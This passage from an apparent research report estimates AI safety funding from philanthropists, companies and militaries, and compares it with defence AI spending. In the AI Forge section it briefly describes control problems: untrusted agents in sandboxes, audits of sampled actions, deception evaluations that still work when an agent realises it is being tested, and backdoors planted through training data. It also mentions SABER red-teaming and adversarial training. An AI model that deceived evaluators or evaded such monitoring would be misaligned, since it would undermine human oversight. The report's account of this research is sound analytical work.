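| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
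| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New shared grant round for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
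| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Open grant-making platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

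The 2025 column mostly records money that funders have given. The 2026 column combines grants, targets (some of them from job advertisements) and Manifund's own projections for the rest of the year.

### Coefficient Giving

Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of $324.3 million for AI and one of $85.0 million from a fund for work outside the AI and biosecurity programmes. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, that fund also pays for projects that strengthen effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some of the fund's money helps AI safety indirectly, but counting all of it overstates spending on AI safety.

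Coefficient Giving's own figure is better. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grant-making put its 2025 commitments for technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. That is $58 million below Manifund's figure and $27 million above the total on the public AI list, so the list must be missing some grants. Only $157 million of the $351 million was for technical safety research, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

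There is no reason to deduct biosecurity from the $1 billion for 2026, although Manifund describes that sum as an allocation for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics. Coefficient said in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to its AI work alone, and it counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Muehlhauser, a Coefficient grant-maker, wrote in May that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026).

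Outsiders can check less than a third of this spending. By mid-October the two public lists showed $287 million of grants for 2026, but Coefficient said it had committed $352 million in August alone. The lists omitted Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The larger problem is that Coefficient reports commitments, and many of its biggest grants cover several years. It approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Spread evenly over each grant's term, that $138 million comes to about $58 million a year while both are running.

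Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. If it pays half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, it would have paid out roughly $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. The true split is unknown, but payments will lag well behind commitments for as long as commitments keep growing this fast.

### The OpenAI Foundation

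The OpenAI Foundation is much richer than Coefficient, but how much it spends on AI safety is unclear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that it made about $41 million of grants in 2025. Almost all of that went to community groups. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million for 208 local organisations across the United States. Manifund's estimate that the foundation spent nothing on AI safety in 2025 therefore seems right.

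The $250 million for 2026 is Manifund's estimate. The firmest published figure is in *Resilience in the age of AI*, where Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That term covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

Only the work on AI models clearly fits the narrow sense of AI safety. Some of the biological and cyber work would fit the broad sense, but the indoor air cleaning and protective equipment that Zaremba also lists would not. If the four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million. This figure is a guess, because the foundation had not published a list of grantees by 1 November.

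The larger sums reported in the news cover all of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its long-term pledge of $25 billion covers both AI resilience and curing diseases.

### The other funders

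Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. In a later job advertisement, Longview said only that its giving in 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than in 2025. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare as well as AI. Astralis said in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and aimed for about $100 million, though "mobilized" could mean raised rather than granted.

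The SFF figure is firmer because it comes from a published list of recommended grants. SFF recommended $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, more than twice the upper end of its own estimate. It lowered the total by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after it announced the results, and it publicly withdrew one recommendation.

Some pledges never turn into grants. The Navigation Fund, a foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Manifund found no sign that the money had materialised and left it out of the table. It also left out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that made $7 million of grants in 2025, so its total is slightly too low in that respect.

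### Money that appears twice

Regranting turns out to matter much less than timing. Three overlaps are large enough to measure:

- BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, so most or all of its $11 million of grants for 2026 may already be in Coefficient's row.
- AISTOF made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and $1.75 million in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, and that money also seems to be in the row for its successor.

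Removing all three takes about $16 million off the 2026 total, or less than 1%. There may be larger overlaps between Longview, Astralis and AISTOF, which all handle other people's money and publish few individual grants.

Double counting is a bigger risk when adding up funding from the recipients' side. The research group FAR.AI said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund itself pooled money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A dollar that went from Schmidt Sciences through the AI Safety Fund to FAR.AI could therefore appear in three sets of accounts.

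Coefficient also buys stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, partly to keep its AI policy grants free of financial interests. These investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The same money could count as AI safety funding when Coefficient invests it and as global health funding when the charity receives the shares.

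### A corrected range

The next table gives a low and a high figure for each funder, in millions of dollars, with these overlaps removed. The high figures count commitments and mostly use the funders' targets. The low figures use the assumption about Coefficient's payments and replace targets with smaller, better-supported amounts.

| Funder | 2025 low | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
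| Coefficient Giving | 260 | 351 | 675 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 33 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 19 | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | No figure | 60 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 24 | 45 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | No figure | 2 | 10 |
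| Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **404** | **506** | **1,025** | **1,716** |

Several of the low figures are judgement calls. Longview's is based on the assumption that it only matches its 2025 giving. Macroscopic's is based on the assumption that AI gets the same share of its money as of its staff, and Manifund counts 11 of its 17 staff as working on AI. The figure for Lightcone Commons is the sum of the contributions that donors had named when it launched. The low figure for AISTOF comes from Trace, Manifund's database of grants, and most of that figure is also a lump estimate.

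Uncertainty about Coefficient's payment schedule accounts for almost half of the gap between the two 2026 totals. Another fifth comes from Longview's target, and about a seventh from the OpenAI Foundation. Yearly payment figures from Coefficient would narrow the range more than any further work on regranting.

The 2025 range is probably a little low because it excludes Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Astralis must have given some of that in 2025, but it doesn't publish yearly totals.

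Funders may also struggle to spend what they have. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grant-maker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but he gave general reasons why a good organisation can still be short of money: it may want other donors, Coefficient may have no staff free to review it, or its extra spending may be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard. If staff time is the main limit, the low figures are more realistic for funders that are still hiring.

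### Growth since 2017

AI safety was a tiny field until recently. The table shows earlier estimates, most of which cover only part of the funding.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All AI safety spending, by an estimate from that year |
| 2019 | $40 million | Donors linked to effective altruism |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, counting only work on advanced AI |
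| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as forecast in September |

Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 is due to the narrower definition used for 2023. Coefficient's technical safety grants alone came to $46 million in 2024, the same as the 2023 figure, which covers a different set of grants. The last three rows are more comparable, and they show commitments doubling in 2025 and then almost tripling in 2026.

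Total funding grew by a little over 60% a year between 2017 and 2025, from $9 million to between $404 million and $506 million. The corrected figures then show it growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4 in one year. In March 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that the organisation's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Six months later it was on track to nearly triple, so forecasts for 2027 deserve little confidence.

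Funders expect much more money if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, because many of their staff and founders plan to give away part of their wealth. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, as Berger supposed, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion a year. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would nearly match the low estimate of what philanthropists gave the whole field in 2025.

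### Dependence on the largest donor

Coefficient provided 72% of the listed money in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The drop is much smaller in the corrected figures, from 64–69% in 2025 to 58–66% in 2026, because much of the apparent growth among the other funders consists of targets.

For 2025, the share of funding that came from the largest donor, Good Ventures, is harder to estimate than the share directed by the largest grant-maker, Coefficient. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors that year but does not say how much of it was for AI. If all of it was, Good Ventures gave only about $150 million to AI safety, or 30% of the high total. That is unlikely, since Coefficient also advises donors on global health, farm animal welfare and other causes.

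Good Ventures alone was to supply about $1 billion in 2026. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million through SFF and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons. Including these gifts raises the share from Moskovitz and Tuna to between 60% and 69%. If they halved their AI giving, commitments would fall by about the total that philanthropists put into the field in 2025.

AI safety has suddenly lost a major funder before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a Future Fund in February 2022, which granted about $32 million to AI safety by August. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. Good Ventures is in a different position, as Moskovitz and Tuna have been giving for over a decade. But many organisations have few other sources of funding. Berger told Smith that research groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic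 support", and Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 before approving the larger two-year grant. Muehlhauser acknowledged that money from other funders is scarcer.

Funding decisions are concentrated too, because Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety donors, some with billions to give. Its judgement therefore affects more money than it spends.

### What companies give to outside researchers

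Nvidia made the largest pledge, promising on 13 October 2026 to provide computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, or five times what Congress gave the US testing centre for FY2026. Nvidia set that value itself, and providing the computing could cost it much less because it makes the chips. Computing also cannot cover salaries, which are what some researchers mainly need.

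Other company programmes are far smaller:

| Company | Support for outsiders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Computing for British research | $250 million over five years |
| Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI | Grants for US and British safety research | $5 million |
| OpenAI | Grants for research on AI and mental health | Up to $2 million |
| Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer | Credits for safety research on open models | Up to $50,000 per project |
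| Four large AI companies and several philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 |

OpenAI also put £5.6 million into the British Alignment Project. If Mercor, OpenAI and the Alignment Project all spent their money within a year, they would add about $15 million to Nvidia's $50 million. The AI Safety Fund's funding is too mixed to count as company money, and the fund is nearly finished. It gave just over $5 million to its latest 11 recipients and will reserve the rest for narrow projects.

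Some support has no published dollar value. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a six-month programme, starting in September 2026, that gives outside researchers stipends, technical help and access to OpenAI's models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes grants of credits, which, like Nvidia's computing, probably cost the company less than their face value. Demand for such programmes seems to exceed supply. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications for grants totalling at most $2 million.

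In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). It will provide AI tools, training and technical help, first to operators of essential services in the United States. Like Britain's National Cyber Shield, the programme pays for defending computer networks, not for studying how AI systems fail. Counting it as safety research would make the companies' outside support look about 15 times as large.

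### Why nobody can total the companies' own spending

The main AI developers all employ safety researchers, but they do not report safety budgets that can be compared across companies. Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in the safety of their models but gives no amount.

One way around this is to multiply estimated staff numbers by the cost per person. One such estimate, made when Anthropic had only 164 employees, assumed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller British company Conjecture had between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total. It used the median salary at each company, from $150,000 to $360,000, and roughly doubled it to cover computing, offices and other costs. The result was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

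That figure is now badly out of date. Berger wrote in March 2026 that people working on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. Assuming the same 25 to 95 researchers, a salary of $1 million each and the same doubling, the total would be between $50 million and $190 million. The companies are much larger now, so the number of researchers is probably much higher too, and doubling salaries may underestimate the cost of experiments on the largest models.

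Safety work and product work overlap, so even better staff numbers would not settle how much companies spend on safety. Training a model with human feedback began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful, so a company could reasonably count the cost as either. Filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks protect the public, but they also protect the company from lawsuits and lost customers. If one company counts such filters as safety and another as product development, their totals will differ even when they do the same work.

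Spending on computing is also hard to measure. Safety teams use the same clusters as the teams that build models, and only the company knows how it divides the time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of much more capable AI. It did not put a dollar value on the promise, and it disbanded the team in May 2024. Even with a full record of chip hours, an analyst would have to choose whether to value them at what they cost the company or at what a customer would have paid.

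## How much safety research do militaries themselves pay for?

Militaries fund some research that closely resembles civilian AI safety work, but the part with a known cost is small. The clearest case, a US university programme called AI Forge, will probably award between $6 million and $15 million a year. Earlier work on reliable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, may have cost up to $200 million a year, though that estimate depends on a generous assumption about how the agency divided its AI money.

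### Why a soldier needs predictable software

An officer who sends out a drone with automatic target recognition needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose one drone misidentifies 1 vehicle in 100 with no pattern to its mistakes, and another misidentifies 1 in 20, but only in fog. The second drone makes more mistakes overall, yet the officer can ground it in fog and trust it on clear days, while no such rule would prevent the first drone's mistakes.

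Enemies also try to cause these errors. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* describes how low-tech tricks can make a targeting system mistake an enemy vehicle for an ally, or a friendly vehicle for a target.

Testing gives only limited assurance. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would almost always have produced at least one failure. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. This bound holds only if the trials resemble the battlefield, and an opponent will look for situations the testers missed.

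Military systems have to work where mistakes can be fatal, act faster than people can supervise, connect to old equipment and pass strict certification. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for universities that want to join the programme, argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

### What DARPA has funded

In 2019, DARPA invited proposals for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that dealt with the doctored images described in section one. According to *GARD* (2022), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the programme's aims included finding out where machine-learning systems are vulnerable and which properties make them more robust.

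In adversarial training, one standard defence, a program repeatedly searches for the small change to a training picture that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. In symbols, training minimises the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* a measure of how wrong its answer is, and the maximum is over all changes *δ* up to a set size. The model becomes harder to fool with such changes but usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures. An attacker may still succeed with a different method, such as a printed sticker.

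GARD produced tools for public use, which Miller (2022) reported on in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. In March 2024 DARPA handed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The department could then start trying them, but the handover does not show that they work in the field.

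Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, concerned vehicles and aircraft whose software learns from data. Engineers normally write a safety case, a structured argument that a machine is safe enough, before anyone uses the machine. Conditions change afterwards, so the researchers worked on monitors that check during operation whether the safety case's assumptions still hold.

Like Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees, in this case of what an AI system can do. The programme is young. DARPA awarded a contract to the research institute SRI International in May 2025, according to its notice *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025).

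DARPA's SABER program focuses on deliberate attacks, whereas much earlier work dealt with natural causes of poor performance, according to the agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). It would pay for a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Each field experiment is to last at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), and the teams may use hacking and electronic warfare against AI-equipped machines on a test range.

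DARPA capped awards under one call for high-assurance AI at $2 million, including any money the recipient put in. The only large figure is for AI Next, a DARPA campaign that paid for all kinds of AI research, not just safety. DARPA reports in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it has spent more than $2 billion through the campaign since 2018.

### AI Forge

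The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "technology development program led by DARPA" on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation and the AI testing centre now called CAISSI. There was already some demand for such research outside the military. A month earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had proposed more research on evaluating AI behaviour, securing AI hardware and preparing for a world with many AI agents.

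For AI Forge, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 to agree on research problems. DARPA published fifteen of the problems in June.

Several of the fifteen problems could have come from a civilian safety group. In interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanism caused a decision, since most current methods show only that some feature was correlated with it. Another problem is finding the cause when a system fails only after a long series of steps, since the cause may be many steps back and the investigator cannot see inside the model.

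DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is broader than Redwood Research's use of the word. But DARPA's control problem on sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what an agent can do) starts from Redwood's assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. Checking each action before it happens would slow the agent too much, so DARPA suggests checking only the riskiest actions in advance and auditing samples of the rest. It also wants evaluations that probe for deception and still work when an agent realises it is being tested.

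The robustness problems include hidden "backdoors" that an attacker plants through training data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to check internet-scale data perfectly, and asks for ways to bound how much damage bad data can do.

#### Awards and rules

DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the programme's website. The cap covers salaries, student costs and overheads. Cloud computing and access to advanced models are extra and have no fixed ceiling, so a project may be worth much more than its cash budget. The cap alone is about two and a half times the average grant from the British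 Alignment Project.

A university may submit one proposal per round. Riverside Research administers the process and passes submissions to a governing council, which picks teams to pitch in person or online. The sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents and commit at least a fifth of their time. Other foreign nationals can take lesser roles with prior approval. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which is unusually open for a defence programme and affects how one classifies it.

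By late August 2026 the first round had closed and 129 institutions had joined, but the website listed no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that DARPA has since cut the list to nine problems for the second round and added assurance as a fourth heading. The assurance problems concern how to verify scientific results that exceed human expertise, and how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

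### Testing offices and weapons rules

Assurance research has less effect if nobody is required to use it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and said this would save more than $300 million a year. Because the office oversees tests of everything from trucks to missiles, AI work was a small part of the loss, and the armed services kept their own test organisations. But the claimed saving exceeds the high estimate of what the US and British governments together spend on civilian AI safety research.

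The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023, before the cut. It requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and again before use. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which leaves less time for the testing that the directive requires.

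Britain has a closer equivalent to the directive than to AI Forge. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, which sets rules on dependability for teams that build or buy AI systems. The ministry's spending on assurance research is hard to separate from the rest of its science budget. The £115 million for defences against AI threats comes to about $38 million a year, but much of it will probably buy equipment and services rather than research.

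### Is it AI safety?

AI Forge has the strongest case for being counted as safety research. An interpretability method works in much the same way on a model that plans air strikes as on one that answers medical questions, and the open licences let civilian researchers use it. Some people in the field also want civilian research to reach the military. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, recommends the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

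Critics can reply that a defence agency asks a different question, which is whether a weapon does what its owner wants. A drone that reliably kills whoever its operator selects could pass every test in AI Forge, whoever the victim was. None of the fifteen problems is about misuse by an operator, although misuse is a large part of civilian safety work in the broad sense. DARPA also holds that the military benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to deal with the resulting security problems, whereas a civilian researcher might conclude that nobody should deploy such a system yet.

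The reply is right about misuse, but excluding work because it serves the owner's intentions would also exclude a good part of the Alignment Project, which has much the same aim.

A better test is whether people outside the military can use the results. AI Forge passes, and most of it fits the narrow sense of AI safety. GARD's public tools also pass, though work on image classifiers counts as AI safety only in the broad sense. SABER mostly fails because it would produce attack methods for battlefield machines and a list of weaknesses in American equipment, which the Pentagon has good reason to keep secret. The same methods could also disable an enemy's systems.

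The money is still not civilian, except for whatever the National Science Foundation contributes to AI Forge. The high estimate for that agency's safety grants may already include that contribution.

### How much the total changes

If AI Forge makes between four and ten awards a year at $1.5 million each, it adds $6 million to $15 million a year. DARPA's older AI Next campaign had $2 billion over about five years, or $400 million a year. In 2022 DARPA's director described four areas of the campaign to the Senate Armed Services Committee. One was robustness and reliability, and another was security and resilience. If the four areas received equal shares, those two would get $200 million a year. That is under 5% of DARPA's FY2024 budget of $4.4 billion, as reported in *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant* by NCSES, the US government's science statistics office.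 The equal split is a guess, and it probably overstates spending on AI safety, because robustness research for a radar or a radio network would count too.

The table shows the effect in millions of dollars a year. The last column adds the government estimate, the philanthropic range for 2026 and the $65 million that companies give to outside researchers. It excludes spending on the companies' own safety teams.

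| Defence research included | Added | US and UK governments | All funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90–249 | 1,180–2,030 |
| AI Forge | 6–15 | 96–264 | 1,186–2,045 |
| AI Forge and half of AI Next's yearly average | 206–215 | 296–464 | 1,386–2,245 |

AI Forge alone raises the total for all funders by about 1% at most. Adding the DARPA guess raises it by 11% to 17% and roughly triples the low estimate for governments, so whether to count this money matters much more in a comparison of public funding than in one that includes philanthropists. Moving the same $215 million out of the defence total makes little difference there, since it is about 3% of the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for narrow military AI, excluding computing, in FY2027.

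## How large is the gap, and what does the ratio mean?

The ratio of defence AI spending to AI safety funding is between about 2 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, depending on the published figures used. With matching definitions on both sides, the US government's ratio is between roughly 60 to 1 and 240 to 1. The British government's is between 7 to 1 and 34 to 1.

A large ratio is not enough to show that safety is underfunded, because that also depends on how big the risks are and what more money would buy.

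### Four ratios from published figures

The ratio is military AI spending divided by AI safety funding, so 100 to 1 means $100 goes to military AI for every $1 that goes to safety. All the figures in this table come from public sources.

| Defence AI spending | AI safety funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $102.5 billion, mandatory request for FY2027 | $10 million, CAISI (the US AI testing centre) in FY2026 | About 10,000 to 1 |
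| $13.4 billion, request for FY2026 | $55 million, NIST's AI money in FY2026 | About 240 to 1 |
| $13.4 billion, request for FY2026 | $566 million, philanthropy listed for 2025 | About 24 to 1 |
| $4.5 billion, FY2027 request for drone-coordination software | $1.85 billion, philanthropy expected for 2026 | About 2.4 to 1 |

The 10,000 to 1 ratio compares a multi-year request that Congress has not granted with one year of actual funding for a single centre. The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI in FY2027, and the ratio between the two requests is about 3,800 to 1. If the Pentagon spread its money evenly over five years, the ratio would be about 760 to 1. Counting only the narrow items in the Department of War request, without the $46 billion for computing, lowers it to 55 to 1.

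Both figures behind the 240 to 1 ratio are too broad, and the errors partly cancel out. Only about $1.4 billion of the $13.4 billion was for AI in the narrow sense, and using that figure would lower the ratio to 25 to 1. But NIST's $55 million is not all for safety either, and also replacing it with CAISI's $10 million would bring the ratio back up to 140 to 1.

The 24 to 1 ratio compares one government's funding request with gifts from private donors in several countries. It is relevant to whether philanthropists make up for a government's priorities, but it doesn't show what those priorities are. The Manifund list also overstates 2025 giving. With the corrected range of $404 million to $506 million, the ratio is between 26 and 33 to 1.

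The 2.4 to 1 ratio compares one of the smallest items in the Pentagon's request with the largest available estimate of safety funding, which includes targets that funders may miss. In August, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview in 2026, but by November it had cut its estimate to $200 million. With the corrected 2026 range for philanthropy, the ratio is between 2.6 and 4.4 to 1.

*AI-Military Integration Under President Trump* (Chaudhry, 2025) puts US government AI funding for defence at 20 to 50 times the amount for other sectors. In Stanford HAI's contract data for 2024, the Pentagon accounted for 74% of the total, which implies a ratio of about 3 to 1. Both could be right if Chaudhry compares defence with each of the other sectors separately. Neither ratio compares military AI spending with funding for safety research, because the other sectors include health, farming and tax collection.

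### Matching the two sides

Congress has never enacted a total for defence AI spending, so the American side of the ratio relies on partial figures. The low estimate is $0.6 billion, the value of the AI contracts the Pentagon signed in 2024. The high estimate is about $2.0 billion, the sum of the Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for FY2025 and a fifth of the $845 million that the 2025 reconciliation law provided for AI over several years.

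| Comparison | Defence AI spending | AI safety funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, strict | $0.6–2.0 billion a year | $10 million a year | 60–200 to 1 |
| United States, broad | $13.4 billion a year | $55–88 million a year | 150–240 to 1 |
| United Kingdom, narrow | £2.5 billion over four years | £240–360 million over four years | 7–10 to 1 |
| United Kingdom, broad | £8.2 billion over four years | £240–360 million over four years | 23–34 to 1 |
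| Three countries against world safety funding, narrow | $1.1–7.1 billion a year | $1.2–2.0 billion a year | 0.5–6 to 1 |
| Three countries against world safety funding, broad | $18–20 billion a year | $1.2–2.0 billion a year | 9–17 to 1 |

The strict American row counts only funding for CAISI as safety funding and leaves out university grants, so its ratio is probably too high. The broad row adds the rest of NIST's AI money and 5% of the National Science Foundation's AI money, which is a guess at the share that goes to safety. Its military figure is a budget request, because no enacted figure covers the same drones and software.

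Counting military-funded safety research would lower the ratio in the strict row considerably. DARPA's AI Forge programme would add $6 million to $15 million a year to the safety total, bringing the ratio to between 24 and 125 to 1. For FY2027, if Congress passed the $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate Appropriations Committee draft and gave CAISI the $27 million that the administration requested, the ratio for those two items would be about 230 to 1.

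The British comparison is the cleanest because both figures are government plans for the same four years, starting in April 2026. The higher safety figure, £360 million for UK AISI, assumes that the £120 million announced for the institute in October covers the last three of those years. That is more than the £300 million for the four military programmes with AI in their names. But most of Britain's military AI money is in the targeting network and drones, so the ratio depends mainly on how much of that spending an analyst counts as AI.

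The world rows compare combined American, Chinese and British defence figures with all government and philanthropic spending on AI safety, plus what companies give to outside researchers. On the narrow definition, the three militaries might spend anywhere from less than this safety total to six times as much. Most of that uncertainty is about China, where estimates range from $0.4 billion in public contracts to $4.3 billion for equipment and research. The higher figure includes some autonomous vehicles, which strictly belong in the broad definition.

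These world rows omit spending on both sides. Including other countries' defence AI would raise the ratio, while including other governments' safety research and the AI companies' own safety teams would lower it. If the US Congress granted the $46 billion for military computing and the Pentagon spent it over five years, the top of the narrow range would rise from 6:1 to about 14:1.

### The trend since 2023

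Only Coefficient Giving has published yearly safety funding figures that allow a reasonable comparison over several years. The table pairs its commitments in each calendar year with the budget request the Pentagon made that year. The narrow ratio leaves out computing.

| Year | Pentagon headline request | Narrow request | Coefficient's AI commitments | Headline ratio | Narrow ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
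| 2023 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $46 million | 39 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $168 million | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 2025 | $13.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $351 million | 38 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2026 | $102.5 billion | $7.4 billion | $1 billion | About 100 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

The 2023 commitments follow a narrower definition of safety, so part of the fall in 2024 reflects the change in definition. The headline ratio then rose ninefold between 2024 and 2026, mainly because the Pentagon added drones and computing centres to its budget heading. The narrow ratio was lower in 2026 than in 2024, although it rose in the last year. The same sources can therefore support both the claim that the gap is growing rapidly and the claim that it is closing.

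The ratio within the US government's own spending does not have this ambiguity. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* cites a 2024 report that put the budget of the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, at $10 million. Congress capped its FY2026 funding at the same amount. The Pentagon's headline request rose more than sevenfold between FY2025 and FY2026, while CAISI's funding did not increase.

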